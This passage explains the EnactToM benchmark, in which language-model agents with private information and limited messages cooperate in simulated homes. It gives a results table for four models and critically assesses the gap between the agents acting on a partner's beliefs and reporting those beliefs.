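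In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the same difference in simulated homes. Each of their 300 tasks gives two or more agents private information, limits how many messages they can send and bars them from some rooms. One agent might know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only its partner can reach the cabinet. Without the message limit, an agent could tell everyone everything and would not have to consider what anyone already knew. The task counts as complete if the objects end up as required. The researchers then ask each agent what another agent knows.

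The researchers had language models write the tasks and rejected any that the agents could not complete with all the private information revealed. This check makes it less likely that agents fail merely because they cannot find or move things. The tasks are divided into standard and hard sets, and for the hard set the researchers gave the writing model more examples of tasks that earlier models had failed. The table gives the average success per run, as a percentage, for the four models with complete results.

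| Model | Standard: completes the task | Standard: reports beliefs | Hard: completes the task | Hard: reports beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Average | 27.9 | 26.7 | 4.8 | 50.6 |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that none of their seven models completed any hard task in all three attempts, although the models got an average of 45.0% of the belief questions right. This comparison exaggerates the gap between acting and answering, because it requires three successes for actions but scores answers on single attempts. On single attempts for both, the gap is still large on hard tasks. On standard tasks it disappears on average, and both Gemini models scored higher on actions than on belief questions.

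The models also answered belief questions better on the hard tasks than on the standard ones, so the hard set's questions may be easier. The published percentages are consistent with 40 tasks in each set instead of the full 150, so the exact figures are uncertain. The results therefore show that a model can do well at reporting a partner's beliefs and badly at acting on them, or the reverse, but they don't show that current models generally understand their partners better than they act.

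Juneja and colleagues examined 40 of the failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what or who could do what. In one, an agent revealed the right cabinet only after its partners had put the object on the wrong one. In another, an agent kept asking its partner to do something in a room the partner could not enter. In some of these cases, the agent may have known what its partners lacked but planned badly. Researchers could rerun the same tasks while giving each agent a correct, continually updated list of what its partners know. This would show how many of the failures come from misjudging others and how many from not using what the agent already knows.
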